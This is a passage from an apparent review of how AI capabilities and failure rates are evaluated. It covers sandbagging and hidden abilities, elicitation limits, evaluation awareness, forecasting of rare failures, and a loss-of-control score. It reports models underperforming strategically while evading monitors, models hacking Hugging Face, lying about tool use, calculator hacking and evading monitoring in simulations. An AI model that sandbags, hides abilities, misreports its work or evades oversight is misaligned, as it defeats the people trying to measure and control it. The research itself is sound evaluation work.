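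OpenAI accepts part of this argument. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, treats any one-time elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what may emerge in use, because scaffolds and prompting methods keep improving. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* replies that evaluations do give a lower bound, but that their whole point is to give an upper one. Safety decisions do need an upper bound, because a lower bound on a model's dangerous capabilities can't justify releasing it.

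Academic research often draws upper bounds from much weaker tests than OpenAI's. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) examined 18,574 papers that evaluate language models. Where they could measure the gap, the median paper tested models that trailed the best available at the time by about 1.3 times the distance between Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its later, larger Claude Opus 4.5. Of the full-text articles on models that can reason at length before answering, only 21 per cent reported whether this feature was on. About half of all abstracts nevertheless drew conclusions about "AI" in general.

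Small losses from poor elicitation can compound. If nine settings each reduce a model's performance by 10 per cent, independently of one another, the model keeps about 39 per cent of its performance (0.9⁹). Gringras and Salahshoor didn't repeat any of the tests with stronger models, so they don't know how many of the conclusions would change.

### Averages and rules

Even perfect elicitation covers only the inputs that testers try. In *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026) worked out when a limited number of tests can support a claim about all the untested inputs.

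Tests can support a claim about average performance on a known mix of cases. If testers draw cases at random from that mix, they can estimate the average to within ε using a number of tests proportional to 1/ε², regardless of how the model works internally. If the model will work in m environments that have nothing in common, testers need about m times as many tests.

They can do much better if the environments overlap. Suppose a medical model will work in 100 hospitals that treat the same types of patient in different proportions. Testers can draw every case from one shared pool and adjust the weights. If a type makes up 10 per cent of the pool but 20 per cent of one hospital's patients, each result for that type counts double there. The number of tests is then at most proportional to

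(1 + V) × log(m/δ) / ε²

where δ is the accepted chance that at least one hospital's estimate is off by more than ε. V measures how badly the best possible pool q fits the hospital it fits worst:

V = min over q of max over i of Σ q(z) × (pᵢ(z)/q(z) − 1)²

Here pᵢ(z) is the share of patients of type z at hospital i, and q(z) is their share of the pool. If no type is more than twice as common at any hospital as in the pool, V is at most 1, so the factor 1 + V is at most 2. Testing each hospital separately would replace this factor with 100.

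Many claims about ability concern every case, not the average. "This program adds correctly" is a claim about all pairs of numbers, and "this model can't write a working exploit" is a claim about all prompts. Wu and colleagues prove that tests alone can't generally establish such claims, even for simple programs. Their argument works as follows for a program that adds two numbers of 20 binary digits each, which gives about 1.1 trillion possible inputs:

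1. Suppose that the program is either faultless or wrong on 270,000 consecutive inputs, starting at a random place in the list.
2. A tester who tries a million inputs has less than a 25 per cent chance of hitting any of the wrong ones.
3. More than three-quarters of the time, the tester therefore sees a million correct answers whichever program it is, and can only guess how many errors there are.

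The faulty program can be very short, since it only has to check whether the input lies between two fixed numbers. Someone who could read the program would see those numbers, just as Agarwal's tester could read the threshold θ. The result does not depend on undecidability, because both programs always stop.

A million correct answers are still strong evidence that a program's average accuracy is high. Even the faulty program is wrong on only about one input in 4 million.

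The proof doesn't depend on what the program's answers mean, so it applies equally to claims that a system can't do something. A model that fails at a million attempts to do something harmful might succeed on 270,000 inputs that nobody tried. Those successes would matter more than a few addition errors, because someone who finds one successful input can use it repeatedly.

Tests can establish what rule a system follows if the testers know enough about the kind of system it is. Wu and colleagues give the example of parity functions, each of which computes whether an odd number of certain binary digits are 1. Any two different parity functions give different outputs on exactly half of all inputs, so a wrong one has only about a one in a million chance of passing 20 random tests. Wu and colleagues expect their negative result to extend to neural networks, including transformers, unless someone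 finds a similar structure in them.

### Judges that see less than the systems they test

Poor prompts and untested inputs would be problems even if the model always performed as well as it could. In *What Lies Beyond Perception*, Mahran (2026) considers what a judge can learn about a system that might perform below its ability.

Mahran describes every agent, including the judge, by which inputs it can tell apart. An agent's partition sorts all possible inputs into groups, putting two inputs in the same group if the agent can't tell them apart. The agent's reply may depend only on which group the input is in. One agent is at least as sharp as another if it can tell apart every pair of inputs that the other can. Often neither of two agents is sharper, because each can tell apart some inputs that the other can't.

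Mahran proves two theorems about an examinee and its judge. The first, which he calls "emulation from above", says that an examinee that can draw every distinction its judge can is able to behave exactly like an agent that sees no more than the judge. It sorts each input into the group the judge would put it in and ignores any finer differences. The second, "detection from below", says that an examinee that can't distinguish two inputs must fail on at least one of them if no reply is acceptable for both. Similarly, someone who can tell red from green can act as if they couldn't, but someone who can't will eventually make a mistake when sorting red and green cards.

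Mahran uses an "echo test" to find the most that a judge can establish. The judge sends an input, and the examinee must send back something that the judge can't distinguish from it. If the examinee passes on every input, it can distinguish any inputs that the judge can. No other test the judge can grade establishes more about which inputs the examinee distinguishes.

Mahran's worked example uses 20 solutions to arithmetic problems as inputs, each with a final answer from 0 to 9 and reasoning that is either valid or flawed. One judge reads only the answers, so it can't tell a valid solution from a flawed one with the same answer. A second judge reads only the reasoning. The table shows how four examinees do on the echo test. The willing examinee returns exactly what it receives, and the others always return a valid solution with the answer they see or claim to see.

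| Examinee | Judge who reads answers | Both judges together |
|---|---|---|
| Reads answers and reasoning, willing to show it | Passes all 20 | Passes all 20 |
| Reads answers and reasoning, hides that it reads the reasoning | Passes all 20 | Fails 10 |
| Reads only answers | Passes all 20 | Fails 10 |
| Reads only answers and mistakes 8 for 3 | Fails 2 | Fails 11 |

With only the first judge, nobody can tell the top three apart. Adding the second judge lets the willing examinee prove that it reads the reasoning, but the one that hides this ability still gets the same results as the one that lacks it. Treating failure as a sign of concealment would make matters worse, because with the first judge it would flag only the examinee that mistakes 8 for 3, which is hiding nothing.

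A sharper judge can therefore raise the lower bound that a willing examinee can reach, and expose an imperfect imitation. Several judges can do this together even if none is very sharp, provided they have different blind spots. Adding a judge that draws the same distinctions as the first doesn't help. But if a model copies a weaker one exactly, no judge of its behaviour can tell them apart. Mahran concludes that anyone who argues from behaviour alone that a model lacks an ability must assume the model is cooperating.

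### How far Mahran's theorems apply

The main limitation is that a system can tell inputs apart without being able to do anything else with them. A program that copies its input distinguishes every input from every other and passes every echo test, but it can't solve any problems. Language models can also copy text, so they may be as sharp as possible by Mahran's definition. If so, their wrong answers come from a lack of competence, about which the theorems provide little information. The only link between sharpness and competence is that a model that can't distinguish two questions with different correct answers will get at least one of them wrong.

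"Emulation from above" also shows only that a suitable way of replying exists. The model might be unable to compute it, or might lack information about how the weaker model would behave. Mahran doesn't claim that real models will reply this way.

"Detection from below" also has practical limits. It guarantees a failure only if the judge happens to try both inputs that the examinee confuses, and trying every input is usually impossible. An examinee that replies at random might also pass by luck. For a given pair of inputs, its chance of passing is at most one in four, or at most one in 4^m if the judge tries each input m times. The theorems don't cover systems that remember earlier questions or systems that only partly distinguish two inputs.

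The conclusion about cooperation survives most of these objections because it depends on the simpler claim that if two systems would behave identically in every test, no test result can favour one over the other. But the two aren't necessarily equally likely, because a developer can still have good reasons to think that a particular model is trying to do well, or that it couldn't hide an ability.

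### When elicitation does bound risk

*When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, sets out what those reasons would have to be. It defines a capability evaluation as something that produces an upper bound on how badly a model will score on some measure of risk in a particular setting. One such measure is the number of backdoors (hidden ways into a system) that a model puts into a company's code each month. The developer builds a similar or easier task, brings out the model's best performance on it, and uses the result to estimate a limit for real use.

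To test whether people could misuse a model, the developer has to compare its testers with the likely attackers. Redwood Research imagines a team of 100 full-time contractors standing in for terrorists who work alone. The team is probably larger and more skilled than all such terrorists combined, so if the team can't get the model to do something, they probably can't either. This conclusion holds only while the available methods stay the same. As scaffolds and training methods improve, the developer has to repeat the tests, and it can act on the new results only if the model is still secure on its servers. If the developer has published the model's weights, the testers would have to stand in for every future researcher in the world.

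For what the model might do by itself, the developer starts by listing plausible reasons for underperformance. For example, the model may be averse to harmful tasks, or it may imitate a mediocre human. General training to follow all instructions should remove any habit that also shows up during that training. If developers include some dangerous tasks, an aversion to harm will probably disappear. Deliberate underperformance on a few important tests might not, so the developer needs separate evidence that it is unlikely. Redwood Research suggests three kinds:

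- The model can't work out how to underperform strategically.
- Its scores fit the trend set by earlier models.
- It does better on easy problems than on hard ones, as one would expect.

All of this evidence is about particular models and may not hold for later ones. Redwood Research judged the models of its time barely capable of the necessary reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released that September, describes tests in which OpenAI pushed the model to evade its monitors. Astra was able to underperform strategically without being detected. This doesn't show that Astra does so without being pushed to, but OpenAI can no longer argue that the model is unable to.

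### Fine-tuning as a stronger test

A developer who can't rule out that a model is underperforming can try to remove the underperformance by fine-tuning the model to do the dangerous task as well as it can, then measure its performance on separate examples. Redwood Research argues that the result is a reliable bound on the model's ability if a model that would underperform in the final test also does so during training, the training penalises it for this, and the penalty changes its behaviour.

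Each condition can fail. Suppose a developer trains a model on five dangerous tasks and tests it on five others. If the model underperforms only on one of the test tasks, the training never penalises it. The second condition fails if people can't recognise or demonstrate the best performance. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, AI agents checked their scores about eight times as often as human participants did. Training such an agent to imitate people might worsen its performance. Barnett and Thiergart similarly object that nobody can supply training examples of kinds of security flaw that people have never found.

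Reinforcement learning rewards whatever works, which lets a model discover its own strategies, but the training can only strengthen strategies the model tries. The third condition can fail even when the training signal is good. For instance, there may be too few examples, or the ability may come from what the model learns over a month of use, which is hard to reproduce in training.

Researchers can check whether fine-tuning recovers hidden abilities by trying it on models built to underperform on purpose, whose abilities are known. Mahran cites experiments by Greenblatt and colleagues in which fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations often recovered the ability. In a later study by Hofstätter and colleagues, prompting was enough to recover it on multiple-choice questions, but for one kind of model only fine-tuning worked on a programming task. These results are consistent with Mahran's theorems,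 which concern a model that stays the same, because fine-tuning changes the model. Adding random noise to a model's weights also changes it. Mahran reports that when Tice and colleagues did this to models instructed to underperform, scores rose significantly in all 17 combinations of model and test.

These checks are encouraging, but researchers can confirm that they have recovered an ability only if they already know the model has it. The researchers also caused these models to underperform, and a model that came to underperform in some other way might respond differently.

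### Safety margins

An upper bound on a model's ability doesn't have to be exact if the developer leaves a safety margin. Redwood Research accepts imperfect elicitation as long as the margin covers any ability the elicitation might have missed. For example, a developer who thinks a model would be dangerous at a score of 50 per cent might add safeguards at 25 per cent.

It is hard to choose the size of the margin. GPT-4 Turbo's score of 5 per cent on the buffer-overflow test would have been far below both figures, but a new scaffold raised it to 71 per cent. The margin should therefore depend on how much scores on similar tasks have risen with better elicitation, and on how much effort has already gone into raising scores on the current test. A large margin makes sense for a new test that one team has tried for a week, while a smaller margin may be enough for one that many teams have worked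 on for months without much progress.

### How companies decide that a model is below a threshold

Many AI companies publish frameworks that specify which capabilities would require stronger safeguards. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) use the term "inability argument" for the claim that a model is safe because it lacks dangerous capabilities. They scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria, many of them adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 per cent. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would accept, so outsiders have little basis for judging whether its safety margins are large enough.

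OpenAI's framework, which OpenAI (2026) still described in May as the foundation of its approach, has two thresholds for each kind of danger, High and Critical. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets when given only a broad goal.

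To measure capability, OpenAI uses the strongest settings, the best scaffolds available and a version of the model that hardly ever refuses. If the model's scores on automated tests stay below levels chosen in advance, an internal Safety Advisory Group may conclude that the model isn't High or Critical and recommend no further action. It may also ask for deeper investigation, such as work by outside experts. The group can therefore conclude that a model hasn't crossed a threshold based on results that the framework describes as a lower bound. Whether that conclusion is justified depends on the group's judgement about how much the tests may have missed.

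Under this framework, OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol High in cybersecurity, not Critical. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test, OpenAI models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Several safety experts argued in Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) that the hack appeared to show that OpenAI's models had already reached the Critical level. A single incident can't meet the first condition for Critical, which requires success against many systems, but it could in principle meet the second if the attack was new, the target was well protected and the models had only a broad goal.

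OpenAI used a different form of argument for its next model, Astra, which had no part in that hack. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, published on 7 August 2026, said Astra's early results were so strong that OpenAI "cannot rule out" the Critical level. The company paused internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security rules. By the release on 3 September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra did meet the threshold.

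The August decision suits the evidence that tests provide, because OpenAI acted without waiting for proof that the model was dangerous. In practice, "cannot rule out" seems to mean that a model has scored well enough to make the ability plausible. Read literally, the phrase would apply to almost every model, since tests rarely exclude an ability completely. Someone still has to decide what counts as plausible, and that question would never come up for a model whose score badly underestimated its ability.

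A threshold also has to be clear enough to test. OpenAI's framework gives two signs that AI self-improvement has reached the Critical level. The first is that a model produces a "generational" improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeps this up for several months. The second is a research agent better than any human scientist. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that nobody has defined a generational improvement or specified how many months are enough, and that about three years' worth of progress would already have built up by the time the first sign appeared. It also points out that no outside evaluator had examined this category, the only such gap in the report on GPT-5.5. It proposes instead that development stop when an independent body finds that models succeed half the time at tasks that take people two months. People could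 test for that, although a model that fell short might again need only a better scaffold.

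## How well failure rates can be predicted before release

Nearly every chatbot can lie about its work or produce hateful text, so developers need to know how often a model will do so after release. That depends on the model's propensities and on what people ask it to do. Developers have to estimate the rate from thousands or perhaps millions of test prompts, while a popular model answers billions.

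### What a clean test is worth

The simplest evidence is a clean test, in which no prompt gets a harmful answer. The rule of three turns such a result into an upper limit on the failure rate. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works out how far it should change someone's opinion of the model. Suppose the model gives harmful answers either at an unsafe rate p_u or at a lower, acceptable rate p_s. If n independent prompts all get harmless answers, the likelihood ratio is

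Λ = [(1 − p_u) / (1 − p_s)]^n

Λ is the chance of a clean test at the unsafe rate divided by the chance of one at the acceptable rate. Multiplying the odds that the model is unsafe before the test by Λ gives the odds after it, so a clean test provides almost no evidence when Λ is close to 1.

AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. Suppose a model fails on none of them, and the acceptable failure rate is half the unsafe one. If the unsafe rate is 1 in 100, then Λ, the probability of this result at the unsafe rate divided by its probability at the acceptable rate, is about 0.073. Someone who thought the two rates equally likely before the test should now think the acceptable one nearly 14 times as likely as the unsafe one. If the unsafe rate is 1 in 100,000, Λ is about 0.997, and the same person's probability that the model is unsafe falls only from 50 to 49.9 per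 cent.

| Unsafe rate | How strongly 520 clean prompts favour the acceptable rate | Clean prompts needed to favour it by a factor of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 13.7 times | 458 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.3 times | 4,602 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.03 times | 46,049 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.003 times | 460,514 |

The model in the last row, which gives one harmful answer in 100,000, has a 99.5 per cent chance of passing all 520 prompts, so a pass does little to distinguish it from a model that never fails.

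When the harm is common, a single harmful answer can be evidence that the model is acceptable. If the unsafe model answers 1 in 100 prompts harmfully, it should give about five harmful answers to 520 prompts and the acceptable model between two and three, so one is closer to what the acceptable model would give. When the harm is very rare, one harmful answer nearly doubles the odds that the model is unsafe, while a clean test shifts the odds far less.

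Kaur's "evidential ceiling" is the most that one result could shift the odds of danger within the testers' budget. Testers who can run at most 100,000 prompts can't halve those odds for a harm rarer than about 1 in 72,000, however well the test goes. For such harms, Kaur recommends looking for other kinds of evidence instead of asking for larger benchmarks.

The calculation assumes that the prompts are independent, but benchmark authors often write many prompts from one template, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. The usual correction divides n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between their results. With ten prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, the 520 prompts count as only about 274 independent ones. Similarly, an expert who asks a hundred follow-up questions, each based on the model's last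 answer, has run only one trial.

That one trial may still provide strong evidence. Suppose an expert's campaign succeeds against 90 per cent of unsafe models and 10 per cent of acceptable ones. A single failed campaign then favours the hypothesis that the model is acceptable by a factor of nine. For a harm with an unsafe rate of 1 in 1,000, getting the same evidence from ordinary prompts would take about 4,400 of them. A campaign that succeeds equally often against both kinds of model provides no evidence when it fails. To tell which kind of campaign they have, testers must try it on a model they know to be unsafe and on one they know to be acceptable. Kaur finds that companies often build models they know to be unsafe but almost never publish how often campaigns succeed against them.

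### Forecasts from near misses

A test that finds no failures doesn't distinguish a prompt that almost produced a harmful answer from one that never would. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses this difference. Because a language model draws its tokens at random, the same prompt may get a refusal 999 times and dangerous instructions once. A prompt's elicitation probability is the chance that one answer to it shows a given behaviour. When that behaviour is producing a particular sentence, researchers can calculate the chance from the model's token probabilities, even if the sentence would almost never appear.

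The largest elicitation probabilities grow in a regular way as the number of prompts increases. Let p(n) be the elicitation probability that one prompt in n reaches. For large n, −ln p(n) shrinks by roughly the same factor each time n grows tenfold. For example, it might halve each time.

| n | −ln p(n) | p(n) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 1 in 500 million |
| 1,000 | 10 | 1 in 22,000 |
| 10,000 | 5 | 1 in 150 |
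| 100,000 | 2.5 | 1 in 12 |

Testers with 1,000 prompts could estimate the first two rows, though they would almost certainly see no failures. By extending the pattern in those rows, they could predict that 100,000 prompts would probably include one that gets a harmful answer in about 1 of 12 attempts.

To make a real forecast, Jones and colleagues give each prompt a score ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with its elicitation probability p. They then fit a straight line to the ten highest scores,

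ln S(ψ) = aψ + b

where S(ψ) is the share of prompts that score above ψ. Setting S to 1/n gives the score that one prompt in n should reach:

ψ(n) = −(ln n + b)/a

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, gives reason to expect such a line for many distributions, but not all.

In their main experiments, Jones and colleagues used requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 900 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, and their forecasts were within a factor of ten 86 per cent of the time. Across all settings, including tests with only 100 prompts, the average error was a factor of about 50. Many of the probabilities were so small that a forecast could be wrong by that much and still correctly indicate a negligible risk. About a third of the forecasts were too low, compared with 72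 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores.

In a smaller and more realistic experiment, researchers sampled whole answers from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Their predictions of whether the most effective prompt would work more than half the time were correct in 75 per cent of cases. The largest simulated deployments had about a thousand times as many prompts as the tests. Going from a million test prompts to billions in use would be a similar extrapolation, but nobody has checked a prediction at that scale.

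Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, address the related problem of estimating how often a model fails on one particular prompt. They took a small model, Qwen 3 4B, and a version of it whose tendency to refuse had been removed. By mixing the two models' token scores in different proportions, they created a series of intermediate models. As the original model's share of the mix rose, the logarithm of the rate of compliance with a harmful request fell roughly in a straight line. They could therefore measure the rate in mixes that complied often and extend the line to estimate the original's rate. This distinguished requests that the original sometimes obeyed from those it never obeyed in 100,000 attempts, using up to 30 times fewer samples than direct testing. They tried only this one pair of models, and warn that the straight line may not hold elsewhere.

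### Kinds of prompt that a test misses

The forecasts of Jones and colleagues tend to overestimate failure rates slightly, according to *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML. The method treats the worst of 1,000 test prompts as roughly a one-in-1,000 case. On a logarithmic scale it is usually rarer than that, so the fitted line makes bad prompts look more common than they are. The method underestimates failure rates by a much larger margin when the test contains no example of some rare but dangerous kind of prompt.

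*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives a fuller version of this analysis, illustrated with a game in which a model must keep a password secret. Most of the prompts came from ordinary templates, but 0.32 per cent were attacks that a program had optimised against the model. A test of 44 prompts has about an 87 per cent chance of containing none of these attacks, while a deployment of 891 prompts has about a 94 per cent chance of containing at least one. If the test contains only ordinary prompts, a line fitted to its results gives no indication of the attacks.

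The same error appears with prompts that real users wrote. WildChat is a public collection of about a million ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. Schwarzer and Niekum took prompts marked as toxic from it and forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its answer with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all 11 models. In one example, chosen for its large error, the forecast was too low by a factor of about 60.

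If a model's behaviour on common prompts is unrelated to its behaviour on rare ones, no forecasting method can predict the rare behaviour from the common prompts alone. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore change the model. They repeatedly split a large set of prompts into a small test and a large simulated deployment, and train the model to reduce the error of the forecast from the test to the deployment. In the password game, this made the squared error on new passwords about 60 times smaller and the worst leaks far less likely.

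Training against a risk score can also teach a model to lower the score without becoming safer. Since the score covered only the first token, a model could have learned to reveal the password later in the answer. Schwarzer and Niekum checked 8,064 longer answers from a larger model and found no leaks after training, compared with 388 before. The method needs examples of the rare prompts during training, so it does not protect against kinds of attack that nobody thought to include.

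### Replaying real conversations

Developers can reduce the risk of missing a kind of prompt by testing with what people have actually asked. In June 2026 OpenAI published a way to do this, which Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe in detail:

1. OpenAI takes a random sample of recent conversations with its current model and removes identifying information.
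2. It cuts each conversation off after one of the user's messages and has the new model write the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Another model grades the replies for each known kind, and the rate it finds is the forecast.
5. After release, the same grader measures the rate in real conversations, so that OpenAI can check the forecast.

The study drew on about 1.3 million conversations with four models in the GPT-5 series, all from users who let OpenAI use their data. It left out business customers, conversations with attached files and OpenAI's programming tool, Codex.

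The main test was on GPT-5.4, which was released in March 2026. Williams and colleagues registered forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour on 6 March, before the release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, when people were already using the model. Nobody on the team had yet looked at the actual rates, so the results couldn't have influenced the new forecasts. The table compares five of the new forecasts with the actual rates, all per 100,000 replies.

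| Behaviour | Previous model, GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the study, reports that the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. This figure also covers two earlier releases, which the team analysed afterwards. The largest errors were "roughly 10x larger" than the median, and the worst for GPT-5.4 was a factor of 21. A developer could plan around a 1.5-fold error, but an unexplained 21-fold error makes it hard to trust any single forecast, as Williams and colleagues acknowledge.

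They compared the simulation with two simpler methods. One was OpenAI's usual safety tests, which use prompts that made earlier models misbehave. Over three releases, the rate of some kind of forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them, and the usual tests did so in seven. The simulation also gave better estimates of GPT-5.4's rates in six of the nine categories where a comparison was possible.

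The other method assumes that the new model will misbehave as often as the last one. The simulation was closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. OpenAI emphasises that the simulation was closer in eight of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. That comparison favours the simulation, because a forecast of no change must be wrong by at least that factor in those categories, and nobody knows beforehand which categories they will be. The simulation was closer in only three of the other nine. Its advantage is that it can warn of a change, as it did for lying about tools, which the other method cannot do.

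To find out where the errors came from, the team replayed GPT-5.4's conversations with GPT-5.4. The model and the users' messages were the same, so any difference from the original rates must have come from the simulation. Most of the largest errors remained. Without them, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was a difference between the software that ran the simulation and the software behind ChatGPT. OpenAI has since fixed this difference. If it was the main cause, later forecasts should be considerably better, but OpenAI needs another release to confirm that.

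### Misbehaviour that nobody was looking for

Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, released in November 2025. The model used its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched for information. OpenAI had no category for this behaviour at the time. Williams and colleagues later found it by running their audit on a simulated deployment of GPT-5.1, which suggests that the method can reveal a kind of misbehaviour nobody had imagined.

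This is only one success, for a fairly common behaviour that the researchers already knew about. The later forecast for GPT-5.4 also shows that identifying a behaviour is easier than estimating its rate, since the largest error was for calculator hacking. An audit of about 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4 found no new kind of misalignment. The team concluded that no new kind had occurred in more than about 3 in 100,000 replies, assuming that the audit would detect anything that appeared at least ten times.

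OpenAI estimates that the method can't measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has less than a 10 per cent chance of appearing in a sample of a million, but a service with hundreds of millions of users could have many such failures a day. OpenAI therefore continues to use testers who deliberately try to provoke bad behaviour.

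Agents are harder to replay than chatbots because their actions depend on files, websites and other programs that have changed since the original conversation. Connecting an unreleased model to live systems could also cause the harm that the test is meant to predict, which is a mild version of Yampolskiy's worry about running a copy of a superintelligence. OpenAI instead used another language model to simulate the responses of the agent's tools. It gave this model the original conversation, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, examples of past responses and read-only access to some services. A judge asked to tell a real run from a simulated one then chose wrongly 49.5 per cent of the time, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. When the simulating model lacked the extra material, the judge chose wrongly only 11.6 per cent of the time.

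### Whether models can tell that it is a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. It undermines any forecast based on tests, because a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test will behave worse in use. Williams and colleagues measured it in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They showed the model a finished conversation and asked whether it was a test, searched the model's written reasoning for remarks that it was being tested for good behaviour, and searched that reasoning for any thoughts about how people oversee or grade it.

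| Conversations | Model calls it a test when asked | Remarks on being tested | Reasons about oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated deployment | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.08% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 62% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.2% | 76% |
| SWE-Bench, a programming test | 100% | 0% | 29% |

The model apparently recognised ordinary tests mostly by their format, such as exam-style questions. A replayed conversation has few such signs because it is real up to the last reply. This is the method's clearest advantage over tests that people write.

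A future model might still recognise a test by noticing a clock that is weeks out of date, or a tool that responds slightly too neatly. The measurements also depend on the model's written reasoning, so the last two columns would miss a model that noticed a test without mentioning it. Several of the misbehaviour categories have the same weakness. For instance, the grader decides whether a model fabricated a fact by looking for signs in the reasoning that the model knew better.

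### What outsiders can do with public data

Only the developer has its users' private conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the simulation with 100,000 public conversations from WildChat. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. When they used these forecasts to predict which of two models would misbehave more in a given way, they were right 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

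Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the comparison to five OpenAI models and found that 95 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. Replaying WildChat conversations produced calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at about the rate seen in use, although the conversations took place more than a year before that model existed.

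Forecast errors for six kinds of misbehaviour connected with tools and longer tasks, such as promising to work in the background, were about 37 times as large as those for the other categories. Most WildChat conversations are short, and few people in 2023 were asking chatbots to carry out long tasks.

### A score for loss of control

No past conversation can show how often models escape human control, because this hasn't yet happened in the lasting sense that worries researchers. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, try to predict it from its parts. They reason that a model must have a motive that conflicts with what people want, the capability to do harm and a way to evade monitoring. Their loss-of-control score is the product of these three factors, each on a scale from 0 to 1:

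score = M × C × E

Multiplying a motive score M of 0.4, a capability score C of 0.6 and an evasion score E of 0.4 gives an overall score of 0.096. If any factor is zero, the overall score is zero. An average would give a highly capable model a substantial score even if it had no harmful motive.

Huang and colleagues measured the factors in 13 models with 29 sets of tests covering traits such as self-preservation, hacking skill and deception. They then ran the models through 400 simulated cases, with 20 versions of each of 20 scenarios. In one scenario, an agent running short of memory can shut down another agent's program to get more. A case counted as a failure only if the agent did the harmful thing and a monitor, OpenAI's older GPT-4.1, did not detect it.

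Across the 13 models, the overall score and the average failure rate correlated at 0.84, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. Predicting which model would fail in which scenario was harder. Huang and colleagues calculated a separate score for each scenario from the three traits most relevant to it, and the correlation fell to 0.57. Squaring the correlations gives the share of the variation that a straight line accounts for, which is about 71 per cent in the first case and 32 per cent in the second.

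The first figure is based on only 13 models, five of them from the same Qwen family. Even if the models were independent, a standard 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 0.54 to 0.95. The models scored between 0.06 and 0.17, but these scores aren't probabilities, so a score of 0.1 doesn't mean that a model will escape control one time in ten. A developer can use the scores to help decide which models to examine first, but not to show that any of them is safe enough.

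A more basic problem is that the simulated cases are themselves tests, so the study shows only that some tests predict the results of others. In at least one scenario, the agent was told to hide a copy of some malware, so a failure there partly reflects obedience. A model that resists people without being told to might behave quite differently. Huang and colleagues accept that they have validated the score only in simulation, because by the time anyone could check it against a real loss of control, it might be too late to act.

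The separate factors may be more useful than the total. GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro had similar capabilities, but Gemini failed more often, mainly because it tended more to evade monitoring. For one Qwen model, Huang and colleagues used the scores to choose which motives to train against and which tricks to warn the monitor about. The model's failure rate in the simulations fell from 32 to 22 per cent. Training on the selected motives alone worked as well as training on all five, and did less damage to the model's general abilities.

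### When future use differs from past use

All these methods assume that future use will resemble the prompts, conversations or simulations that researchers have already seen. Kaur shows that without such an assumption, even a perfect test places no limit on failures in use. A model might fail only on a kind of prompt that is almost absent from the test but makes up most of what users send.

Benchmarks differ from ordinary use. Kaur compared two benchmarks with about 9,000 real requests and found that benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real requests, by two measures of similarity. This may not matter for deliberate misuse, since attackers don't write like ordinary users, but there is no large public collection of real attacks to check this against.

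Even a close resemblance may not be enough to predict the rarest failures. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two sets of prompts can be almost identical by common statistical measures while their worst cases differ by any amount. For example, if only two prompts in a billion are of a new and very dangerous kind, they barely affect any average but determine the worst outcome.

People also constantly change how they use models. Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehaviour typically varied more from week to week under a single model than from one model to the next, although OpenAI's changes to the models' instructions may explain some of the weekly variation. Using the most recent conversations should help with gradual changes. It helps less when a new model can do things its predecessor couldn't, because people will then give it tasks that appear in no earlier conversation. Attackers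 also change their prompts once they learn what a model resists.

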